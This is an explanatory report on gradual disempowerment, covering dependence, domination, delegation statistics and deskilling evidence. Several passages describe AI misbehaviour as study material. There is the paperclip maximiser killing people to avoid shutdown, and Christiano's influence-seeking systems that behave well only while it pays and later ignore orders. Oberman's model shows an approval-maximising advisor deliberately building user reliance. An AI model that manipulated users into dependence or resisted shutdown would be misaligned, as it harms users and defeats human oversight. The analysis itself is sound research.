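# Human dependence on AI systems and gradual loss of control: definitions, arguments and law

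## Slow loss of control and why law finds it hard to reach

Gradual loss of control is a process in which people and institutions hand tasks to AI systems one at a time, for ordinary reasons, until they can no longer take the tasks back. This can happen without any system escaping, rebelling or deceiving anyone. Writers on AI risk contrast it with sudden loss of control, in which a very capable system defeats the people who are supposed to oversee it. Unlike a sudden takeover, gradual loss of control may have no identifiable culprit or date.

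Reliance is using a system's output to act or decide, whether or not one could manage without it. Dependence is being unable to reach an important goal without a given system or provider, except with great difficulty or expense. A person can rely on a tool every day without depending on it. The worry is that reliance turns into dependence without anyone deciding that it should.

### Sudden and gradual loss

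The best-known example of sudden loss of control is the paperclip maximiser. As Kasirzadeh retells it in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill people so that they cannot switch it off, or use their bodies as raw material. The argument assumes that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and that having more resources and staying switched on make very different goals easier to reach. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) uses the military coup in Chile as a human parallel. On 11 September 1973, the military overthrew the elected government of Salvador Allende, six months after his coalition had raised its vote to 44 percent, and the dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years.

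Suppose the owner of a small shop starts using an AI system for her accounts. In the first year it sorts receipts. In the second it drafts the tax return and she checks every line. By the fourth she only signs. When her bookkeeper retires, she sees no reason to hire another. Nothing has gone wrong, and the accounts may well be better. But if the provider triples its price, or the tax office disputes a return, she can neither do the work herself nor judge it. Her exit cost (what it would take, in money, time and harm, to stop using the system and do the task another way) has risen every year without appearing on any bill.

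Institutions can also lose control gradually. Chin's example is the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when leading US share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion of market value. The US securities regulator attributed the fall to one very large sell order and the selling that high-frequency trading algorithms then added. The move to automated trading had taken years. The example is limited, as Chin partly concedes, because nobody lost their autonomy and prices recovered the same afternoon. It supports the claim that firms can build, through many separate decisions, a market that fails faster than people can react, but it is weaker evidence of any permanent loss of control.

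*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an imagined case that fits more closely. Firms and politicians adopt AI systems because the systems help them beat their rivals, who then adopt them too. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the systems had the better strategy. The board still has formal authority, the legal right to decide, but it has lost much of its effective control, the practical ability to use that right.

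### Where the idea came from

Kasirzadeh traces the fear of rule by machines from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through Alan Turing and the cyberneticist Norbert Wiener. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Bostrom, gives a developed account of a slow ending. It sorts the ways humanity could lose its future and places a badly programmed superintelligence among the "bangs", or sudden disasters. The "whimpers" include a civilisation that evolves gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have all but disappeared.

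Bostrom's mechanism was competition. Machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them would be fast. Some things people value, such as play, may not be the most competitive use of resources in such a world, and agents who spend resources on these "hobbies" would fall behind those who do not. They could fall behind in a relative sense, keeping what they own while their share of all resources shrinks, or in an absolute sense, with their holdings shrinking until they die out. Nearly perfect property rights would limit them to relative decline. A society could also tax the non-hobbyists, but one that did so alone would fall behind societies that did not. Bostrom suspected that only a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, could protect the hobbyists. He called his account a suggestive narrative and did not claim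 to have proved it. Human dependence plays no part in it. Later writers share his distinction between relative and absolute decline, and the thought that such a process may be easier to prevent than to stop.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes how people could gradually lose control through ordinary institutions. Christiano argues that trial and error works well for goals that can be measured over short periods. It can find out what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot in the same way help Bob work out whether he should. Institutions already pursue measurable proxies, such as profit for value to customers or reported crimes for safety, and people correct the proxies when they notice problems. As the systems pursuing these proxies grow more powerful, people lose the ability to reason their way to those corrections. People do get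 richer for a while, so informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone recognises the failure. Some states may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of Christiano's post concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while doing so benefits them. That scenario mostly ends in a crash, but he also allows for a quiet ending in which military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he gave two reasons why people could not undo delegation once it had reached an enormous scale: they would have no other options, and the system they had built could stop them. These are separate problems. The shop owner faces a small version of the first but not the second, and most of the evidence about present AI systems concerns the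 first.

Kasirzadeh formalized this contrast as two hypotheses. In her "decisive" hypothesis, the danger comes from abrupt, large-scale events. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Most of the disruptions she lists, including disinformation, discrimination, surveillance and cyberattacks, are harms in their own right. This gives the law at least a starting point, since people can complain of each harm as it occurs.

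In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave the hypothesis its current name. They argued, in six claims, that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation, and would serve them less as AI systems replaced it. Disempowerment here means losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It is relative if people stay well off and absolute if they cannot secure basic needs, a distinction close to Bostrom's earlier one. In this account, the individual steps need not be harms. A firm adopts a system because it does the work better or more cheaply, and a firm that holds back loses business to those that adopt it.

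Researchers disagree about how much follows from such steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, because people may keep their decision rights, their alternatives and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They hold that a case for disempowerment must show that authority is transferred, that human agency then erodes, and that every realistic means of reversing the change then disappears, with separate evidence for each stage. 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

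### How much people already delegate

Anthropic and Google have published figures on how much of their coding they delegate to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that as of May the company's AI system, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The figure is self-reported, and Nolan (2026) noted in *Fortune* that the company was preparing to go public, which gives it a reason to show its product at its strongest. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google's chief executive put the AI-generated share of new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code.

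GitHub, the largest host of computer code, has data on far more than one firm. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* reports GitHub's count that AI agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposed change that takes effect only once it has been accepted. A Japanese account of the same data, @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, reports that in February projects accepted 83% of AI-assisted pull requests within two weeks, compared with 86% of the rest. By September the acceptance rate for AI-assisted requests had risen to 90%, while the rate for the rest had hardly changed. Either better code or laxer checking could explain the rise.

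These figures do not cover the whole economy, or even all of programming. EconoTimes points out that nobody has measured the industry-wide share. More importantly, the figures measure reliance, not whether people could still work without AI. An 80% share is compatible with a workforce that could return to writing its own code next Monday, at a slower pace, and with one that could not. Anthropic's account has a few hints about its own staff. One employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they no longer know why. The company expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it once Claude's code is as good as human code, and an automated Claude reviewer already reads each proposed change before it merges. When one supplier's system both does the work and checks it, staff get less practice at both. But these are anecdotes and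 expectations from one company, and they do not show that anyone there has lost the ability to write code themselves.

### Acts and conditions

If the ability did disappear, at Anthropic or in the shop, it would be hard to say which law anyone had broken. Most legal rules are conduct rules, which forbid or require specified acts. A speed limit, for example, applies to a driver, and a court can decide whether the driver kept to it without examining the general state of the roads.

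In the shop owner's case, a court would find a provider who sold a useful product, a bookkeeper who retired and an owner who agreed to everything. Her consent matters because an act that would otherwise wrong someone is often lawful when that person has freely agreed to it. Across an economy, a wrongdoer is even harder to find, since each firm automates partly because its competitors have. Chin classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and "multi-agent", a label for harms that nobody can trace to a single party.

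Chin sees a different obstacle to intervening earlier, with the companies that build the systems. On this view, the danger comes from general capability, which is also what customers want, so most of the risk has to be managed downstream, where people use the systems. The tests that leading developers run before release focus on sudden loss of control and on help with weapons and cyberattacks, so a model could pass all of them and still be the kind of product that a ministry comes to depend on.

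A ban on delegation would also be hard to time. Early in the process, nobody could yet point to harm from a useful practice, and by the end people could no longer manage without it. If Christiano is right that there may be no recognisable point of failure in between, a legislature will not get a clear signal to act. Existing law may even encourage delegation. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, and Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems carry few equivalent costs.

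Conduct rules can work against slow, collective harm. Millions of lawful and useful purchases of household refrigerators damaged the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 responded by phasing out the chemicals responsible. This worked because there was a specific ingredient to ban, and manufacturers could replace it and still make refrigerators. Some causes of dependence may be similarly specific. A law can, for example, prohibit a provider from deliberately making it expensive to leave. But the shop owner could become dependent on a provider that has done nothing of this kind.

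The alternative is a condition rule, which applies whenever a certain state of affairs exists, however it came about. For example, a law can set a maximum concentration for a pollutant in a town's air and oblige the authorities to act when the air exceeds it, even if every factory and driver has kept within their own limits. The prohibition of slavery also applies to a condition, though a far graver one. Such rules don't require finding a culprit, but they depend more than a speed limit does on a way to measure the condition across a whole population, a level at which it becomes unacceptable, and somebody with the duty and the means to correct it. All of these exist for air pollution, but it is not even settled that dependence on AI is always bad. 80,000 Hours grants that some versions of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent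 AI systems run for them.

Whether a law could forbid dependence itself, or only some of the acts that lead to it, therefore depends on questions that must be answered before drafting. What separates dependence from heavy but harmless use, and how do individuals, companies and governments move from one to the other? Do institutions serve people because the institutions need them, and if human influence weakened, would it stay weak? Can anyone measure dependence well enough to set a limit? Where law already regulates conditions rather than acts, or harms that no single act creates, what has made it work, and would any of that work for a whole society's dependence on AI?

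## What dependence is, and how it differs from reliance, subordination and domination

How often people use something is poor evidence of how badly they would fare without it. A shop that uses an AI system for its accounts every day does not depend on it if a bookkeeper on the staff could take the work back next week. But a household may go decades without calling the fire brigade and still depend on it, because it has no other way to put out a serious fire.

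### Emerson's theory of power and dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson objected to treating power as something a person simply has. As Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, pointed out, the same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another, so "X has power" means little until someone adds over whom. He located power in the relationship and derived it from dependence. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the goals that B can help or hinder, and falls with how easily A can reach them elsewhere, counting what the alternatives cost. B's power over A is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome. Emerson's central claim is that the power of each party equals the dependence of the other:

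Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Emerson left the exact formula for dependence open, but we can illustrate it by dividing the importance of a goal by its availability elsewhere, with both scored from 1 to 10. The shop owner from the previous section gives proper accounts an importance of 8. While her bookkeeper is there, the alternatives score 4, so her dependence on the AI provider is 2. When the bookkeeper retires, the alternatives drop to 1 and her dependence rises to 8. The provider's dependence on her is only 0.1, because her fee has an importance of 1 and the availability of other customers is 10. Emerson calls the difference between the two sides' dependence a power advantage. The bookkeeper's retirement raises the provider's advantage from 1.9 to 7.9 without any action by the provider.

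The balance of dependence can also shift when the stronger party comes to need the other less. In Emerson's example, two children are each other's only playmates and take turns fairly. A third child then moves in and befriends only the first. The first child now needs the second less, and Emerson predicts that the first will slowly come to dominate their games, even if none of the children understands why. Similarly, if an AI system can do some of the staff's work, their employer needs them less, but they need their wages as much as before.

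It therefore matters both how far people depend on AI-run systems, meaning the firms, markets and public bodies whose work AI does, and how far those systems still depend on people. If both kinds of dependence are high, each side has power over the other (Emerson stresses that a balanced relationship still contains a great deal of power). The danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe arises when people's dependence on the systems stays high while the systems' dependence on people falls.

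Emerson lists four ways to restore balance. The weaker party can want the goal less or find another source for it. The stronger party can come to want more of what the weaker one offers. Or the weaker parties can unite, as workers did when they formed unions, so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to. Uniting works only if they have something to withhold, and a strike loses much of its force if an AI system can do the strikers' work. Emerson separates all four from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. If the shop owner learns to like whatever terms the provider sets, she will be more comfortable, but the provider will have as much power over her as before.

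### Tools, suppliers and systems with their own ends

In Emerson's theory, the parties to a dependence relation are people or groups, and either can make demands of the other. A carpenter's dependence on a hammer gives the hammer no power over him, because a hammer can't make demands. AI complicates this because a user may depend on a tool, on the company that supplies it, or on a system that itself chooses goals.

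If the shop owner downloads a model and runs it on her own computer, she may depend heavily on the tool but not on anyone continuing to provide it. If she rents access, her dependence gives the company power over her, because it can raise the price, change how the system behaves or close her account.

Whether an AI system could be a party in its own right depends on what counts as an agent. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the political philosopher Philip Pettit defines an agent as a system that can reliably bring about a goal as circumstances change, guided by its representations of its surroundings. Some agents, like a team of lifeguards, have a ready plan for each of a few emergencies. Others, like a local council, work out new plans as new situations arise. Pettit applies this definition to human groups, but it doesn't mention consciousness, and an AI system that plans its way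 through unfamiliar tasks could plausibly meet it. Such a system may still be pursuing a goal it didn't choose, as when a firm tells it to cut costs and leaves it to devise the plan. As long as the firm can change that goal or stop the system, people who depend on the system depend on the firm. If the firm can no longer do either, they depend on something that no person directs.

Subordination is a separate matter. It means standing under another's direction, so that its instructions settle what one does. An employee with three other job offers is subordinate at work and barely dependent on her employer, while a patient on a ventilator depends on it completely and takes no orders from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes warehouse and delivery workers whose "bosses" are algorithms that assign work and penalise slow workers by cutting their hours or even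 dismissing them, usually with no way to contest the result. These workers are subordinate to the algorithm's output whether or not it has any ends of its own. (The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, uses "subordination" for ranking as another person's inferior. On that usage nobody could be subordinate to a company or a machine.)

### Power that nobody uses

Domination is exposure to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other never uses it. The idea comes from Rome, where a slave counted as unfree however much the master allowed. Pettit's modern version starts from single choices. Another agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. If an employer could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets everyone say what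 they like at election time, she speaks only with the employer's permission, which on Pettit's account is not freedom.

Pettit considers such power serious only when it is power over the basic liberties, the choices a person needs in order to live well in a given society, such as managing her own affairs or moving house. Protection is adequate, even if it is not absolute, when people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social norms can sometimes achieve this as well as law can.

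Pettit speaks of "independency" on the will of another because "independence" suggests self-sufficiency, which freedom does not require, so depending on something does not in itself reduce freedom. He also holds that an agent dominates only if it already has the power to interfere, and that the mere possibility of some agent acquiring this power is not domination. AI systems therefore do not dominate a ministry that can still overrule them, no matter how likely it is to lose that ability later. The ministry faces a risk of domination, and how worried it should be depends on how probable that loss is.

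### Does domination need a dominator?

To call something domination is to object to how people treat one another, so bad weather and disease do not dominate anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether the objection must be to a particular person or group. Pettit and his collaborator Frank Lovett hold that to be dominated is to have a master, which may be a person or an organised group. On their view, laws, customs and markets can give power to a master but cannot themselves be masters.

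The case against purely interactional accounts of domination, which look only at the two parties, goes back to labour movements that applied the republican idea of freedom to industrial work. Because a few people owned the land and tools, a worker who had not yet signed a contract had no particular boss but could not refuse to have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a reading of Marx on which the market dominates owners too, since they must produce whatever is most profitable or go out of business. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, also rejects a purely interactional account. According to the encyclopedia's summary, she argues that an escaped slave who mugs an elderly slaveholder briefly has power over him, but the slave is still the dominated one because of the society's law and customs.

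When applied to AI, the agent view focuses on whoever holds the power: a provider that can close accounts at will, an official who controls a benefits system, or perhaps an AI system with goals. Pettit adds that an agent must be aware of its means of interfering before it can dominate anyone, so whether an AI system dominates its users would depend partly on how it represents its own position. The natural remedy on this view is to check the power-holder with appeals, notice periods and a right to leave. But if firms hand over work to AI only because their rivals do, and nobody can stop the process, then nobody is dominating them, though something may still be wrong that has to be described in other terms.

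On the structural view, competition itself can dominate firms. Breaking one provider into ten would let each firm choose its supplier, but the firm would be just as unable to refuse them all, so the remedy would have to change the conditions under which every firm competes. This view fits gradual disempowerment better, but it applies "domination" both to a provider that can cut a customer off on a whim and to a market that leaves the customer no alternative. Because these may need quite different laws, the agent meaning, on which only an agent can dominate, is more useful here, and "dependence" and "disempowerment" can describe the rest.

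### Disempowerment, and control of what

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales separates three forms that human disempowerment could take. "Domination" is illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but she does not disempower the players, because they consent and her decisions are for their benefit. "Incapacitation" is losing the capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friendships and some meaning. "Disenfranchisement" is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised but comfortable, which is close to relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot secure basic needs, is an extreme case of incapacitation. Bales is concerned with AI systems that seize power, so his categories describe what people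 might lose but do not show that piecemeal delegation would lead to those losses.

Bales distinguishes power over someone, which comes at that person's expense, from power to do things, which need not. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and also leaves other people more able to act. Growing AI capability therefore disempowers people only through some further step, for instance if AI systems take up resources that people need. Bales also notes that AI systems would gain little from commanding people unless human labour was useful to them or human resistance was a threat. Very capable systems might have no such reason. But on Emerson's account, the less such systems need people, the less bargaining power people have. Neglect is then more likely than command, and it could incapacitate or disenfranchise people without anyone ruling them.

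A different approach begins with what people want to be able to do. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on loss of control rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not have come about anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, and a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. The authors distinguish the "entity" that sets a goal from the "system" it uses to reach it, and give four requirements for being in control:

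- The entity can set goals and change them.
- The system has a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting.
- The system has enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in its way. (The authors borrow the term "requisite variety" from cybernetics.)
- The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with one another and with the overall goal.

Keeping control in this sense does not require control of AI systems. A town with no say over how any AI model behaves could still control its food supply if it could notice shortages, decide what to do and get food delivered by other means. It could also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. They add that control always belongs to someone in particular and at some level, so a department may lose control while the organisation above it keeps it.

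Chin and colleagues' definition of control helpfully corrects the habit of treating control of AI as the whole problem, but it does not replace the idea of domination. A person with an indulgent master may set her own goals and reach them every day for years. She is in control if "reliably" in the definition describes only her record so far, but not if her success must also survive a change in the master's mood. Chin and colleagues leave the standard of reliability to the context and to whoever sets the goals, so their definition does not settle her case.

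### Hard cases

Satellite navigation has almost completely replaced navigation by the stars. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of chatbot use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) treat this as a loss of skill and not of power, because a traveller without the skill can still see the world accurately and act on her values. That seems right for a driver, who has road signs and could buy a map. But a sailor far from land with no other way to fix his position does depend on the satellites. If their operator could degrade the signal at will, the sailor is also open to domination, at least where his basic liberties are at stake. A second way to fix his position would remedy this, even if he never learned to navigate by the stars.

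The severity of a person's dependence is a poor guide to whether anyone has been wronged. Some people would die without their pacemaker, so their dependence on it is extreme. But nothing is wrong with that dependence, because the device has no will, gives no orders and greatly enlarges what they can do. They would have a complaint only against a person or company that could alter or disable the pacemaker without answering to anyone.

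A household that depends on grid electricity can buy a generator, and may find the cost of leaving the grid tolerable. A whole country could not do the same within a month, because there would not be enough generators or fuel, so an alternative open to any one household is not open to all of them at once. A supplier that could disconnect its critics would dominate them, whereas a storm that brings down the lines dominates nobody, though it may show that a government has prepared badly. Where rules limit disconnection and the supplier needs its customers' payments, the dependence is deep but mostly harmless.

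A patient who trusts her doctor relies on his judgement, often cannot check it, and may follow his instructions exactly. Some feminist critics of Pettit object that his theory makes all such care look suspect, since even the most devoted carer could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is that domination depends on what the carer could do without penalty. This is better than replying that only abuse counts as domination, which would leave a patient wholly at the mercy of a kind doctor with no complaint. Because a professional regulator, courts and the chance of a second opinion prevent the doctor from harming his patient at will, she is dependent, and subordinate within limits she has accepted, but not dominated. The same trust in an AI system would be as acceptable only if there were equally effective checks.

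People disagree more sharply about the kindly master. His slave may be well fed and never receive an order, so domination can be complete without hardship or active subordination. Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a benevolent superintelligence would stand in the same relation to humanity, and that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2025) is less troubled in *Freedom, AI and God*. In *Super-AI*, Charles Sturt University's summary of his argument, he says that if such rule were bad, it would not be because people lost freedom, provided the ruler tried to give them as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons.

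The disagreement is about whether an agent's internal restraint can ever be enough to prevent domination. Pettit has held that it can't unless it makes the agent unable to interfere, as a deep neurosis might. A human master's restraint almost never meets this condition, because he can change his mind. The case of an AI system is less clear, since training might conceivably remove its ability to interfere altogether. That would satisfy Pettit's condition, but Luck's guardian would not, because it keeps that ability.

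In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a mild, far-sighted state that attends to its citizens' pleasures and keeps them in permanent childhood by sparing them the trouble of thinking, though they still elect their guardians. This is the closest of these cases to gradual disempowerment. The citizens depend on the state for nearly everything and follow its many small rules, but nobody mistreats them. If their votes could redirect the state, Pettit would not call them dominated. If they have lost the habit of deciding to the point that they could not choose a different course, their vote gives them formal authority without effective control. Chin and colleagues would say that they can no longer set goals, and in Bales's terms they have lost part of their capacity to build their own lives and are close to disenfranchisement. Anyone who thinks that running one's own affairs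 is part of a good life will find something wrong with this, but someone who cares only about comfort will not.

### A working definition

From here on, dependence has the following meaning: *a person, organisation or society depends on a system or provider for a goal when the goal is important to it and it could not reach that goal without that system or provider, except at a high exit cost.*

The definition sets a threshold for dependence, which Emerson treated as a matter of degree, and leaves its measurement for later. Whether a cost is "high" depends on who would have to pay it, since a bill that a bank could easily pay might close a shop. It also depends on the time allowed. A hospital might be unable to replace a system by Monday but able to do so within two years, so anyone claiming that it depends on the system should specify the period. For a whole society, the relevant cost is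 that of everyone leaving the system at the same time. The definition does not require anyone to notice the dependence, to have caused it deliberately or to be worse off because of it.

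## How individuals come to depend on AI systems

Using an AI system can make a person more dependent on it, either by weakening her other ways of reaching a goal or by making the goal matter more to her. A doctor who lets software search medical images may get worse at searching them herself. A driver who always follows the recommended route gets out of the habit of choosing one. A lonely man who confides in a chatbot may come to want its company more and see less of his friends. In each case, using the system makes it harder to stop, which leads to more use.

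### Deskilling

Deskilling is losing an ability through lack of practice, or never acquiring it. It starts when a system takes over part of a task and the person practises that part less or pays it less attention. As their unaided work gets worse, the system looks better by comparison, so handing over more seems sensible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this process "enfeeblement" when it happens to humanity as a whole.

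Researchers can look for deskilling with a withdrawal test, in which they take the system away and measure how well people do without it. One such test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. The clinics then used the system on some days and not on others, at random. The researchers compared the examinations 19 doctors did without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those they did without it in the three months after.

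Each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

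The study compared two periods, and other things changed between them, so it was not a randomised test of deskilling, even though chance decided which days had AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after.

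Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the system, and point to an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using polyp detection software. A doctor used to seeing a marker on the screen may search less thoroughly on days without the system. She could presumably correct this as soon as she noticed it, whereas recovering a lost skill would take retraining, so her exit cost would be much higher if she had lost skill.

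A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed altogether. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a rougher measure than adenoma detection because it relies on the doctor's own estimate of size.

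| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the system was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the system was removed were 0.93 times those before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is compatible with a modest loss but, if the two measures are comparable, not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The evidence on inexperienced doctors is weaker. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all of them had gained up to two years of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

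Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect may fade once the system is permanently removed. It may also be that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the system much, since their detection rate did not rise when they had it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2026), by Okumura and colleagues, also found no decline in unaided detection after AI arrived. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls the result reassuring, though the study covers three years in which doctors could have improved for other reasons. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians and found only the Polish study.

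### People who have not yet learned the skill

Students and trainees who rely on AI can fail to build skills in the first place. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave Turkish high-school students a chatbot built on GPT-4, a 2023 model, while they practised mathematics, then tested them without it. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice than classmates who had only books and notes, but worse in the exam. A version that gave hints but not answers improved practice even more and largely removed the harm. The exams came soon after the practice, so the trial measured how much students learned from their lessons, not how their abilities changed over years.

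*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar trial at Anthropic with programmers who were learning an unfamiliar code library. Participants were randomly assigned to do programming tasks with or without an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it. The AI group understood the library less well and, on average, was not significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations, or otherwise kept thinking about the code, tended to learn more than those who let it do the work. But they chose how to use it, so part of that difference may reflect existing differences between the participants.

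An earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no such loss of skill among beginners who used Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. While using the model, they scored 1.8 times as high as a control group for the correctness of their code. They did about as well as the control group when working without it, and slightly better a week later, though that difference was not statistically significant. The tasks also had them modify code by hand between uses of the model, and this practice may have prevented a loss of skill. Codex was also much weaker than current models and left beginners with more to do.

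*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that experiments of this kind repeatedly find that people do better work with AI, but that their unaided ability afterwards is unchanged or reduced. It adds that results vary substantially with how the interaction is designed, and cautions that these experiments do not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

Data from outside the laboratory are consistent with the idea that how people use AI also matters. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, a style of practice that the study links to AI was associated with slower growth in skill. This association did not appear among users who had made the team lists for two international competitions, the ICPC and the IOI. The study suggests that qualifying for competitions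 without AI selects for people who use it to supplement their practice rather than replace it. Because users chose their own style of practice, slower learners may simply have been more likely to turn to AI.

None of the experiments tests the whole loop. They measure whether help reduces people's unaided ability, but not whether those who lost the most ability went on to ask for more help.

### Deference to the system's judgement

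A person can stop using a skill without losing it. Checking an AI system's answers takes time and, if the system is usually right, usually finds nothing wrong. It is then reasonable to check less, but a person who does so notices fewer of the mistakes that would give her a reason to check more. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. After a year, she follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone, though she still wants to go to the same places.

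Oberman turns this into a mathematical model of a system that can only give advice. Many people regard such a system as safe because the user can always ignore it. In the model, the symbol ε stands for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. She does what the system recommends with probability ε and what she would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε. After each exchange, ε changes:

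new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one exchange and 18.5% after two, and levels off at about 67% if the exchanges continue.

Oberman asks when a system that maximises its users' approval would build reliance on purpose. In each round, the system can either give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less useful message that makes the user more reliant. The second option earns less approval now but more later, because Oberman assumes that people who already defer to a system second-guess it less and rate it more highly.

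In his worked example, the reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 points and raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 points to every later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the gain over the 14 later rounds totals about 0.097 points, less than the 0.1 points lost. With 16 rounds, the gain is about 0.102 points, which exceeds the loss. If the relationship had no end, the best policy would be to send 64 such messages in a row, until the user followed the advice about 47% of the time, and then return to giving the most helpful answers.

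The numbers are invented, so 15 rounds can't be taken as a safe length for a real conversation. The example shows that the same system with the same reward can behave differently depending on how long it remembers the user. Testing it in short sessions could therefore miss the problem. Checking before release that no single message can do much harm would not help either, because the effect of a later message depends on how much the user has come to rely on the system by then.

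Two other safeguards are more effective in the model. A limit on ε that the conversation cannot change would, if anyone could enforce it, protect part of what the user can still achieve, whatever the system tells her. Wiping the system's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, because the system loses its memory before it can benefit from that reliance. Neither safeguard undoes the effects of advice she has already followed, and both make good advice less useful by limiting the system's influence or memory.

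The model is not based on data from users. It assumes that a person either obeys advice or ignores it, which leaves out the driver who sees an odd detour, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. It also assumes that her goals stay fixed and, as Oberman acknowledges, it leaves out deskilling. If the driver also forgets the roads, even a complete reset of her reliance would not restore her old ability.

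### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

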